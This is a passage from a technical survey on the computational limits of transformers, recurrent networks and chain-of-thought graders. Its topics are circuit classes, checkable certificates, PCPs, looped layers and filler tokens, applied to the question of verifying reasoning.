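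Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the result to deeper networks in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer* (2024). They proved that an L-layer transformer whose positions read only earlier positions cannot compose L functions in sequence unless its width grows as some power of the input length. With one more layer, a far narrower network is enough. The proof treats the positions as parties that exchange limited messages, without limiting what each party can compute privately.

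The result from Chen and colleagues avoids the barriers for TC0 because it covers only narrow networks, whereas TC0 allows any polynomial size. It also has little bearing on permutation tracking. The functions they compose are large tables that take many bits to communicate, but a block of instructions for rearranging five objects, however long, has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which seven bits can describe.

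### Permutation tracking in trained networks

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested whether trained networks need more layers to track longer lists. They compared three tasks, each with 60 possible states. The first uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. He and colleagues later used this restricted version, which is still complete for NC1. The second task is adding numbers on a 60-hour clock, where order doesn't matter. The third combines the same kind of rearrangement, but of four objects, with a five-hour clock. Order matters in this task, but it is in TC0.

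Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy at each list length, up to a few dozen steps. On the five-object task, transformers needed more layers for longer lists. So did S4 and Mamba, two state-space models, which update a memory as they read but in a way that allows parallel training. The researchers proved that these models are in TC0 too. An ordinary recurrent network with one layer handled every length they tried.

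The theory predicts this rising depth if TC0 is smaller than NC1. But transformers and state-space models also needed more layers for longer lists on the four-object task, which constant-depth circuits can solve. These architectures may be able to compute only part of TC0, or suitable weights may exist that training doesn't find. The extra layers on the five-object task could have the same causes, so the experiment doesn't show that the gap between TC0 and NC1 limits these networks at such short lengths.

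## Certificates that a constant-depth circuit can check

Permutation tracking is hard for a one-pass grader because the grader receives only the instructions and the claim. Suppose the certificate lists the order of the objects after each of the 1,000 instructions. Each order takes 7 bits, so the list takes 7,000 bits. The grader then only has to check that each instruction turns the order before it into the order after it.

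Each test reads 21 bits: 7 for the order before, 7 for the instruction and 7 for the order after. A circuit of depth 3 can compare these with a table of all 14,400 combinations of an order and an instruction. The 1,000 tests run in parallel, and one AND gate combines their results with a check that the last order matches the claim. The whole circuit has depth 4 for a list of any length and needs no threshold gates.

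A forger can change which test fails, but at least one always will. In the three-instruction example, the row goes from A B C D E to B A C D E, then E B A C D, then A B E C D. Suppose the false claim is that the row ends as A B E D C. If the certificate gives the first two orders correctly, the third test fails. If it gives the second order as E B A D C instead, the third test passes but the second fails. The first wrong order in a list always follows a correct one, so the test between them fails.

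The certificate can be shorter if each test does more. Listing every fourth order takes 1,750 bits, but each test then has to combine four instructions, which takes two rounds of pairing. Each further doubling of the gap between listed orders halves the certificate and adds a round. He and colleagues apply this to process reward models, which grade reasoning step by step. A one-pass process reward model can check a running product, but if a step involves serial work that isn't shown, the model has to redo that work to grade the step.

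### Writing out a whole computation

Any computation can be checked this way. The grid used to convert programs into circuits has one row per step, and each cell depends on only three cells in the row above. If the certificate contains the whole grid, a circuit can check all the rows at once instead of computing them in order.

Parity makes a small example. The machine below starts in the state "even", changes state whenever it reads a 1, and moves one cell to the right at each step. On the input 101 the grid is:

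| After step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, even | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 0, odd | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, odd | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blank, even |

The machine's state appears in the cell it is visiting. If a forger changes the last cell to "blank, odd", the test on that cell fails, because a machine that reads a 1 in the state "odd" must move to the next cell in the state "even". AC0 circuits can check this grid even though they can't compute parity.

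The same method covers all of NP, the class of problems whose answers a polynomial-time program can check given a polynomial-length certificate. The new certificate consists of the old one and the grid of the program's run. An AC0 circuit checks that the top row contains the right input, that every cell follows from the cells above it, and that the bottom row accepts. Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2012) call this result folklore in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth*. In the other direction, a polynomial-time program can evaluate any uniform family of AC0 circuits. With certificates, uniform AC0 verifiers and polynomial-time verifiers therefore decide the same problems.

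Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin used such a grid in the early 1970s to show that satisfiability is NP-complete. The proof in *The Cook-Levin Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) starts from any machine that is allowed to guess and decides its problem in p(n) steps. True-or-false variables describe the contents of each cell, and short clauses express the local rules. The resulting formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some grid ends in acceptance, so the assignment is a certificate that AC0 can check.

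### How long the certificate gets

For a run of T steps, the grid has about T² cells, each with a constant number of bits. If T is n², the certificate is about n⁴ bits long, up to a constant factor. For a run of a million steps, the grid has about a trillion cells, nearly all of them identical to the cell directly above.

A log of the run is much shorter. For each step, it records the machine's state, its position, the symbol it read and the symbol it wrote. A position takes about log T bits, so the positions take about T log T bits in total, or some 20 million for a million steps. The state and symbols add a few bits per step. The circuit must also check that each symbol read is the one last written at that position. It does this by comparing all pairs of entries at once to find an earlier visit to the same position with no visit in between, which still takes only constant depth.

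Another standard method converts a computation of t steps into a circuit of about t log t gates. The certificate lists the output of every gate, and each test reads only three bits: a gate's two inputs and its output.

Permutation tracking needs only 7 bits per step because, apart from a counter, its program stores only the current order. In general, a certificate for a program with S bits of memory can record the whole memory at each of T steps, which takes S × T bits, so its length grows with the number of serial steps. When the original program needs no guesses, checking the certificate takes at least about as much total work as running the program, and the certificate reduces only the depth.

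### Paths, cuts, refutations and prices

Many problems have certificates that are shorter and more natural than a full record. For example, a chain of functions, each calling the next, certifies that one function in a program can end up calling another. In a program with 1,024 functions, the chain needs at most 1,024 names of 10 bits each. A circuit looks up all the links at once.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this example to explain why language models might verify better than they generate. It treats an argument as a network whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose links are valid inferences. Checking a given path through the network is in TC0, whereas deciding whether a path exists is NL-complete. P-complete problems arise if a conclusion may need several premises together. The theorem assumes that the model can look up whether an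 inference is valid, but judging this may be most of the work of checking an argument in ordinary language.

A different certificate shows that no path exists by marking a set of functions that includes the first function and excludes the second. The grader checks that no function in the set calls one outside it, since any path from the first function to the second would need such a call. The certificate takes 1,024 bits, one per function, and a circuit can test all 1,047,552 ordered pairs of functions in parallel. *Small Depth Proof Systems* (Krebs, Limaye and colleagues, 2013) uses such a set to certify that no path exists in networks with one-way links.

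A resolution refutation shows that no assignment satisfies a formula. Its one rule applies to two lines if one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. Whatever else the two lines contain, joined by "or", must then hold:

1. p or q (given)
2. p or not q (given)
3. not p or q (given)
4. not p or not q (given)
5. p (from 1 and 2)
6. not p (from 3 and 4)
7. contradiction (from 5 and 6)

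To check a line, the grader looks up the two lines it cites and applies the rule. The grader can check all lines at once because it doesn't need to know whether line 5 is true before checking that line 7 follows from it. However, each line must cite only earlier lines, or two false lines could support each other.

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums. One example is to maximize 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6 and x ≤ 3. The choice x = 3, y = 1 satisfies the constraints and gives 11. Adding twice the first constraint to the third gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no other choice gives more. The multipliers on the three constraints, 2, 0 and 1, are a solution of the dual program. Every linear program with a maximum has multipliers that prove it in this way.

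Finding the best value is P-complete, but checking it only takes multiplications and sums of many numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. If the certificate also lists the partial sums, an AC0 circuit can check it.

### How attention looks up a cited line

A transformer can follow a citation with one attention head. Suppose the vector for each line contains the line's number, its contents and the numbers of the lines it cites. With 1,024 lines, each number has ten binary digits, which the network can represent as ten entries of 1 or −1. To score a pair of lines, the head multiplies the cited number by the other line's number, entry by entry, and adds the results. The sum is 10 for the cited line and at most 8 for any other.

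If the learned matrices multiply these scores by 5, the cited line's score is at least 10 higher than any other. Softmax then gives that line more than 99.9% of the weight, even with 1,023 other lines, and the citing position receives an almost exact copy of the cited line's contents. A resolution step needs two such heads, one for each citation. The feedforward layer then applies the rule to the three lines, if they are short enough to fit in one vector.

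The last position still has to compute the AND of the line tests. If one line in 1,000 has failed, an equal average over all lines gives only 0.001. But if an attention head scores failed lines 10 higher than the others, a single failure receives about 96% of the weight. If no line has failed, the head averages only zeros. A few layers with suitable weights are therefore enough to check a long refutation with short lines, but the score gap has to increase slightly as the refutation gets longer.

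### Proof systems with a few inputs per gate

The circuits above have AND gates with one input for each test. Beyersdorff and colleagues asked what circuits can do when both the depth and the number of inputs per gate are constant. A verdict could then depend on only a fixed number of input bits, so such a circuit can't check a long input. They therefore consider circuits that take a proof and output a statement. Every output must be true, and every true statement must have a proof that produces it.

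For permutation tracking, the proof that a list of instructions returns the objects to their starting order is the list of intermediate orders. For each neighbouring pair of orders, the circuit outputs the instruction that leads from one to the next, so each instruction depends on just 14 bits. Any list of intermediate orders produces instructions that return to the start, and every such list of instructions can be produced from its own intermediate orders. A claim about any other final order reduces to this case if we add one instruction that takes the objects from that order back to the start.

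Other proof systems turn false statements into true ones. One NP-complete form of satisfiability encodes a formula with one bit for each possible three-variable clause. The proof is a formula and an assignment, and the circuit deletes every clause that the assignment does not satisfy. The output formula is therefore always satisfiable, and each output bit depends on four bits of the proof.

Yet no such system exists for strings that contain exactly one 1, which AC0 circuits can recognize without a certificate. Suppose each output bit depends on at most c bits of the proof. For each position, some setting of at most c bits puts the 1 there, so at least one in 2^c of all proofs produces that string. Each proof produces only one string, so the number of possible strings, n, can't exceed 2^c. With 1,024 positions, some output bit must depend on at least ten bits of the proof, and this minimum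 grows with the length of the string.

Beyersdorff and colleagues also use a longer argument to rule out majority. So the difficulty of solving a problem doesn't reliably indicate how local its proofs can be. Krebs and colleagues showed that gates with a polylogarithmic number of inputs, meaning at most some power of log n, are enough for majority and for every language that a finite-state machine can recognize. One-pass transformers don't have the stricter limit on gate inputs, since an attention head can read every position.

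### Reading a few random places

All of these verifiers read the whole certificate. Reading less of an ordinary certificate is risky. If one step in 1,000 is false, a verifier that tests 100 random steps misses the error 90% of the time.

The PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, dates from the 1990s. It shows that certificates for any problem in NP can be rewritten so that the verifier reads only a constant number of bits, at random positions. The verifier always accepts a properly written certificate for a true claim. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least one half, whatever the certificate contains. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

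The rewriting has to spread every error over much of the proof. Suppose two strings of 7,000 bits differ in one position. The parity of the bits in a random set of positions differs between the two strings half the time, because the set is equally likely to include or omit the position where they differ. If the certificate listed each string's parity for every possible set, the verifier could compare the strings by reading one bit from each list. A few more random reads would test whether the bits in a list are the parities of a single string. But each list would contain 2^7,000 bits.

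Later encodings are far shorter. *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n)* (Gay and Jeronimo, 2026) reduced the length to about n log n bits for a circuit with n gates and wires. The best earlier proofs had several logarithmic factors. The one remaining factor comes from recording how values travel along the circuit's wires. For a computation of t steps, the length is about t(log t)². Gay and Jeronimo call the constants "absolute but astronomical". Whether the length can be proportional to n is still open.

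*Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (Anshu, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker result by more elementary means. It converts a circuit into one that detects errors even if an adversary corrupts many bits at every step. The new circuit encodes all the bits jointly, so that no small group of physical bits holds any one of the original bits. If it only repeated each bit many times, an adversary could change all the copies of one bit.

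The protected circuit is itself a constant-depth checker for a transcript of the computation, and the proof is a record of that circuit's run. To reach a false verdict, a forger must either break the rules in many places or trigger many of the built-in error detectors, so random reads will probably find a broken rule or a triggered detector. The number of reads is polylogarithmic rather than constant.

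This adds no depth to a one-pass grader that can already read the whole certificate. The theorem would help most with certificates too long to read, if a separate program chose the random places and passed on only those bits. But language models don't write their arguments in such codes, and sampling a few sentences from an ordinary argument gives no similar guarantee. Gay and Jeronimo's verifier also spends polynomial time processing the circuit before it reads any of the proof.

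### When steps are not local

A constant-depth grader can check a step only if the step identifies what it depends on and follows from it by a shallow rule. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which studies how to learn graders for chains of reasoning, assumes that each step can be checked "locally", given the problem and all the preceding steps. A constant-depth circuit needs a stronger assumption. For example, the statement "after the next 1,000 swaps, x is 3" depends only on the problem and the preceding steps, but checking it requires tracking all 1,000 swaps.

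Formal proofs can also leave out work that the checker must do. In a proof assistant such as Lean, one line may state that two expressions are equal by definition. To check that line, the program replaces names with their definitions and evaluates both sides until they match, which can take millions of steps. Writing each replacement on its own line would make the steps local again but could make the proof enormous. Alternatively, the grader could run the proof assistant as a tool.

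Informal proofs seem to have the same problem. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, found that graders improved substantially when they could write longer reasoning. Taking a majority vote over many judgements by gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had little effect and did worse than letting the same model reason for longer. *Hard2Verify* suggests that grading is inherently sequential because the grader must process the steps one after another. This is not true in general, since a circuit can check all the steps of the tableau at once. More likely, steps in informal proofs leave out work that the grader has to write out.

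Even when every step is local, joining the tests with an AND requires each test to be very accurate. If a trained grader wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000, and these errors are independent, it will accept a correct certificate of 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

The certificate may also exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, or about 1.5 million bits, can easily hold the permutation example but not the 20-million-bit log of a million-step program. A list of intermediate orders is easy to divide among several passes, because each part needs only the last order from the part before. A refutation is harder to divide because a line may cite any earlier line, so each pass would need copies of the lines it cites from other parts.

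Some claims may have no short certificate. If a social network contains 300 people who are all friends with each other, a list of their names proves it, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that always works when no such group exists. Cuts and dual solutions are special because they are short proofs of negative claims. Short proofs for all tautologies, the formulas that are true under every assignment, would exist only if NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most theorists doubt that the two classes are equal, but nobody has disproved it.

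Known limits apply to particular proof systems. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many lines to refute the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole among n holes. Samuel Buss then found polynomial-length refutations in a stronger system whose lines can express counting. Restricting the verifier has not settled the general question either, since Krebs and colleagues could not rule out proof systems for tautologies even with constant depth and a constant number of inputs per gate.

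## Extra layers, repeated layers and blank tokens

A grader whose number of layers grows with log n can still do the permutation-tracking check without a certificate by using the pairing method, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions.

### Layers in proportion to log n

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) implement the pairing method in a transformer. A block of eight layers runs once per round, and nine other layers run only once, so the ten rounds needed for 1,000 instructions take 89 layers in total. The same weights work for every length, and the design works for any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. If the weights may differ between rounds, four layers per round plus five more are enough, or 45 layers for 1,000 instructions.

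Many of these layers only determine which positions still hold a product in each round and which of them to combine. This requires dividing position numbers, which attention can do. To divide by 5, a head at position 10 looks up position 10/5 = 2. The match is exact, so 10 is a multiple of 5 with quotient 2. At position 13, the lookup for position 2.6 finds no exact match. Later heads copy the quotient 2 from the nearest earlier multiple, position 10, and count the positions since then to get the remainder, 3.

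By the same arithmetic, a fixed network with 32 layers can fit six rounds, enough for 64 instructions, and one with 80 layers can fit 18 rounds, enough for 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 instructions because they count fractions of a round.

Their second theorem covers graph connectivity, including networks with one-way links. Each round takes two layers. The first layer checks, for every three points i, k and j, whether known paths lead from i to k and from k to j. The second layer checks, for every pair i and j, whether any k passed the first check. With 18 other layers, a network of 1,024 points takes 38 layers. But every triple needs its own position in the input, so the transformer also needs over a billion blank tokens. Eighty layers would be deep enough for two billion points, but the transformer would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens.

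### How many layers trained networks need

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, on the version of permutation tracking with 60 rearrangements. They measured the longest list that each network could track with at least 95% accuracy. For the best networks with 6 to 24 layers, the relation was roughly

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the list therefore takes about five more layers. The formula gives about 310 steps for 24 layers and 1,000 steps for 32 layers, which is more layers than the experiments covered. The hand-built transformer with four layers per round handles only 16 steps with 24 layers, so the trained networks handled far more steps for the same number of layers, though they were allowed some errors. The formula's constants seem to depend on the training set-up, since the eight-layer networks that He and colleagues trained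 reached about 110 steps, whereas the formula gives 31.

Extra width helped much less. With six layers and vectors of w numbers, the reach was about 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 steps, so doubling the width added only about seven steps. Reaching 1,000 steps by widening alone would take vectors of about 2¹⁴⁵ numbers. This figure extrapolates far beyond the four widths tested, but it agrees with the theory, since a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially.

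### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues between a 12-layer block run twice and a model with 24 separate layers. Both were trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model was worse at predicting text but scored higher on mathematical word problems, with 34.3 against 29.3.

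Looping can also make a serial method easier to learn. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), the task is to follow a chain of hops through a permutation. At a high learning rate, a looped network with an effective depth of 32 layers learned the task, but ordinary networks with 2 to 32 layers all failed. At a lower rate, the ordinary 32-layer network succeeded too, so the failures came from training, not a lack of depth.

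The extra depth still takes time. In *StateLoop* (2026), going from four loops to five made text generation 25% slower. Training can also become unstable, because every loop contributes to the updates of the same weights. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports that a small model trained with six loops and no stabilizing techniques collapsed. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended at 1,311, compared with 26 for the model without loops.

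A grader could in principle run more loops on longer inputs, but *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that loops beyond the number used in training can help only within a finite window. If a grader trained with 10 loops can track 1,000 instructions, running 20 loops may not let it track a million.

### What blank tokens add

Blank tokens, also called padding or filler tokens, are symbols such as dots that carry no information about the problem. Like any other extra input, they make the circuit wider but not deeper.

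Suppose a grader has to confirm that no three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero. There are a million ways to choose three positions in order, but attention compares only pairs of positions. With a million blank tokens, each blank can test one choice. If positions and blanks are numbered from zero, blank 123,456 retrieves the numbers at positions 12, 34 and 56 and adds them. Another attention layer then checks whether any sum is zero.

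*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* uses this idea to evaluate any formula of first-order logic with majority quantifiers. A formula with k variables needs about nᵏ blanks, one for each way to assign positions to the variables, and the number of layers depends only on the formula. These formulas define exactly uniform TC0, so fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blanks compute exactly that class. Blanks therefore give one fixed network enough room for checks that need n¹⁰ gates, but they don't make permutation tracking possible unless TC0 equals NC1.

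Looping the layers adds the missing depth. With polynomially many blank tokens and about (log n)ᵈ loops, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class solved by threshold circuits of depth (log n)ᵈ. Together, the classes for all d make up NC, the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve in depth bounded by some power of log n. These transformers still can't predict the output of an arbitrary program unless NC equals P.

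*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that these results hold for both softmax and averaging attention, and that wider vectors add no expressive power once each position can store about log n bits. But precision does matter. With a fixed number of bits per number, the corresponding circuits lose their threshold gates, and more loops raise the class to AC1, AC2 and so on. AC1 contains NC1, so even a low-precision transformer can track permutations if it has enough loops and blank tokens.

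### Filler tokens in trained models

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that, in early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Small transformers could learn to use filler, but only if their training included worked reasoning that could be done in parallel.

Newer models benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports Ryan Greenblatt's finding that counting to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. Brauer and colleagues found similar effects in two open-weight models on short systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't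 help, as the theory would predict, because a position in these models can only read earlier ones.

They then looked at what the models computed at the blank positions. Without filler, the intermediate values of a problem appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots as filler, these values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This suggests that filler spreads the computation of one ordinary pass over more positions without adding serial steps.

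The answers also depended on these values. When the researchers copied the internal state at the dots from one problem into another, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of candidate answers to the second. It became the output only 6% of the time, so the dots carried some of the computation but rarely determined the result alone.

The benefit varies a lot between models and tasks. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models answer immediately, with and without a count from 1 to 100. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

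| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is hard to interpret. The researchers couldn't insert the filler into that model's reply, so the gain may partly reflect which attempts they could count. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks without filler, which left almost no room for improvement.

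Some of the gains may not come from extra computation. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading the question, and accuracy still improved. Those positions can't have computed anything about the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. In all these tests, models answered questions rather than judging someone else's answers, so the benefit for graders is a guess.

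### Recurrent networks that track order

Recurrent networks suit permutation tracking, but most have to update their memory one token at a time, which makes training slow. Linear recurrent networks avoid this by multiplying the memory by a matrix and adding a vector. Two such updates in a row equal a single update of the same kind, so a computer can combine them in pairs, as it can with permutations.

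The choice of matrices determines what the network can track. To track parity, it needs only one number h as memory, starting at 0. A 1 in the input replaces h with 1 − h, and a 0 leaves h unchanged. On the input 1011, h becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the number of ones is odd. This works because each 1 in the input multiplies h by −1 before adding 1. If the multiplier were 0.5 instead, a run of ones would give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and rounding would eventually erase the difference between odd and even counts.

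Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved this for matrices in general. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it doesn't turn, and a negative one flips the vector. A linear recurrent network with finite precision cannot compute parity at every length if its matrices have only positive or zero eigenvalues. Most such networks had this restriction. Allowing eigenvalues from −1 to 1 raised a simple network's accuracy on parity from chance to perfect, including on strings several times longer than those in training.

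Swapping two objects needs a negative eigenvalue for the same reason. To turn the pair (3, 7) into (7, 3), the matrix has to reverse the difference between the entries. A matrix that can only shrink the difference can at most bring the entries together at (5, 5), which no longer shows which object was which. A matrix that reverses one difference and leaves everything else unchanged is a reflection (or Householder matrix). Swapping the first two of five objects takes one reflection, but moving the last object to the front takes four because it amounts to four swaps.

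*DeltaProduct* (2025) therefore applies several reflections per token. Its networks couldn't learn permutation tracking when their eigenvalues were restricted to between 0 and 1, even at the training length and however many factors they had. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) finds that networks tracking five objects need four reflections per step, the number expected from counting swaps. With three, accuracy was 27% at step 32. Fewer reflections can be enough if the network has to name the whole rearrangement instead of following individual objects. The 60 rearrangements in the restricted version behave like the rotations of an icosahedron, and any rotation in three dimensions can be made from two reflections.

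Suitable matrices don't guarantee that training finds a solution that works on longer lists. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), every recurrent model tested had low accuracy on five objects at 512 steps after training on lists of 128 steps. Memory can also fade when the state is uncertain. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives an example in which the memory keeps 90% of its size at each step, so less than 0.003% remains after 100 steps. The network can restore the size by resetting its memory once the state becomes clear. The wider eigenvalue range seems safe, since Grazzi and colleagues used it to train language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without losing stability.

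Linear networks also lose little parallel speed. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that circuits of two-input gates can simulate these networks at a depth only slightly greater than log n. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, they estimate the overhead at a factor of about three. Nonlinear recurrent networks probably need depth proportional to (log n)², which is 16 to 20 times log n at these lengths.

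In return, nonlinear networks can solve harder problems. Merrill and colleagues tested a version of graph connectivity in which each point has at most one outgoing link and the links arrive in order, which is still complete for L. All the networks did well on graphs of up to 100 points, the sizes used in training, but only the nonlinear one stayed almost perfect up to 300.

Every recurrent grader also lacks the transformer's ability to look back at any earlier token. Such a grader could track the order of five objects with seven bits of memory, but to check a long refutation whose last line cites the third line, it would have to keep the third line in memory until the end.

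## Graders that write out their reasoning

A one-pass grader can avoid the serial work if it is given a certificate. A language model can write its own. It produces text one token at a time, and each token comes from a new forward pass that reads the problem and everything written so far. The text it writes before its verdict is its chain of thought.

Suppose a grader has a separate token for each of the 120 orders of five objects. It reads the instructions "swap the first two", "move the last object to the front" and "swap the first and third", followed by the claim that A B C D E ends as A B E C D. Four passes settle the matter:

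1. The first pass looks up the first instruction, applies it to A B C D E and writes B A C D E.
2. The second pass reads that token, looks up the second instruction and writes E B A C D.
3. The third pass applies the third instruction and writes A B E C D.
4. The fourth pass compares the last order with the claim and accepts.

With 1,000 instructions the grader needs 1,001 passes, but none of them does more than find an instruction and consult the same 120-by-120 table.

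Within a pass, information only moves up from one layer to the next, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the network writes it down and reads it back. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A 40-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform a computation up to 40,000 layers deep. A token from a vocabulary of 30,000 carries only about 15 bits, but that is enough to record the order of five objects, which takes seven.

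The network also has to find the right instruction at each step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that it can do this by counting. One head averages a value that is 1 at a start marker and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/k at the kth instruction. A similar average over the written tokens gives 1/k at the kth step of the chain. Layer normalization then turns 1/k into the vector (1/k, 1, −1/k, −1), scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the counts are equal and smaller otherwise, so the instruction with the largest product is the one the grader needs.

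The product is 0.990 for counts of 2 and 3, but for 999 and 1,000 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, which a 32-bit number cannot distinguish from 1. The proof assumes that numerical precision grows with the input and that the head always picks the highest score, however narrow the margin. Binary addresses, like those used to look up cited lines, avoid the problem up to any fixed length.

### What a given number of tokens can do

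| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| about n | every regular language, and every problem that a Turing machine solves in linear time |
| polynomially many | exactly the problems in P |

Ten tokens can't replace the ten rounds that the pairing method needs to track 1,000 permutations (second row). The first round produces 500 results, and a token can record only one of them. The vectors at earlier positions can't hold the rest of the work, because a position never receives information from later ones. Ten extra layers can do more than ten tokens because each layer can do a lot of work in parallel.

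Li and colleagues prove the limit with a circuit that checks every possible chain in parallel. If each token is a single bit and the grader writes ten, there are 1,024 possible chains. For each chain, the circuit runs ten copies of the one-pass circuit to check that the network would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the verdict that follows it. With about log n tokens, the number of possible chains is still polynomial in n, and the circuit's depth is still constant. Merrill and Sabharwal say they know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens helps.

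A linear number of tokens is enough for permutation tracking, and the same construction works for any finite-state machine. For general programs, each token records the state a Turing machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves in one step. One attention head averages all the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, and another looks up the last symbol written there. The chain of thought is then a compact log of the run, which could also serve as a certificate, except that the grader writes it. A run of t steps takes t tokens, so polynomially many tokens are enough for every problem in P.

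They cover nothing more, because an ordinary program can simulate the transformer. Each of the n + t passes reads at most n + t positions, so the total work is about (n + t)², ignoring logarithmic factors.

This count also yields a separation that doesn't depend on any conjecture. A single pass takes about n² operations, and by the time hierarchy theorem some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in about n². A transformer that writes n³ tokens can solve these problems, but no fixed one-pass transformer with about log n bits of precision can. Writing would therefore add power even if TC0 equaled P. It is still a conjecture that writing helps with permutation tracking in particular.

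More tokens continue to help beyond that point. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that n^1.01 tokens can solve problems that n tokens cannot, and similarly for any larger polynomial. They start from a cruder result, that t⁹ tokens can solve problems that t tokens cannot, which follows from converting chains into programs and back. Suppose that n^1.1 tokens could solve no more problems than n tokens. Padding the input with blanks makes the same number of tokens a smaller power of the input's length, so the supposed equality also applies one level up, and n^1.2 tokens could solve no more than n^1.1. Repeating this step eventually contradicts the cruder result.

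The constructions have some unusual requirements. Merrill and Sabharwal assume averaging attention and a slightly generalized form of layer normalization, and for Turing machines they also assume that no position attends to itself. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* uses weights and activations with only three possible values, but its network's depth grows in proportion to log t. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) describes an earlier construction in which the network's size and precision are constant. That construction needs a context window only as long as the program's memory, but it writes a number of tokens proportional to that memory for every step. A program with 1,000 memory cells that runs for a million steps would need on the order of a billion tokens.

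### A separate network for each length

Li and colleagues get a larger class, P/poly, from the same polynomial number of tokens. Each token in their construction is the output of one gate in a circuit. The vector that marks a position also stores the next gate's type and the indices of its two inputs. Suppose gate 3 is the NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the network writes 1 for gate 3, then looks up that value and input 2, which are both 1, and writes 1 for gate 4.

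A transformer that writes out its reasoning takes about T tokens to evaluate a circuit with T gates, regardless of the circuit's depth. It uses the same number of layers for every circuit, whereas the transformer that reads a circuit from its prompt and evaluates it in one pass needed two layers for each level of gates.

The extra power comes from the position vectors. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, so these vectors can hold an advice string, and the networks can even decide the unary halting problem. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for every length and get the class P. A deployed grader also has one set of weights, so P better describes what it could do with unlimited time and context.

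### How short the chain can be

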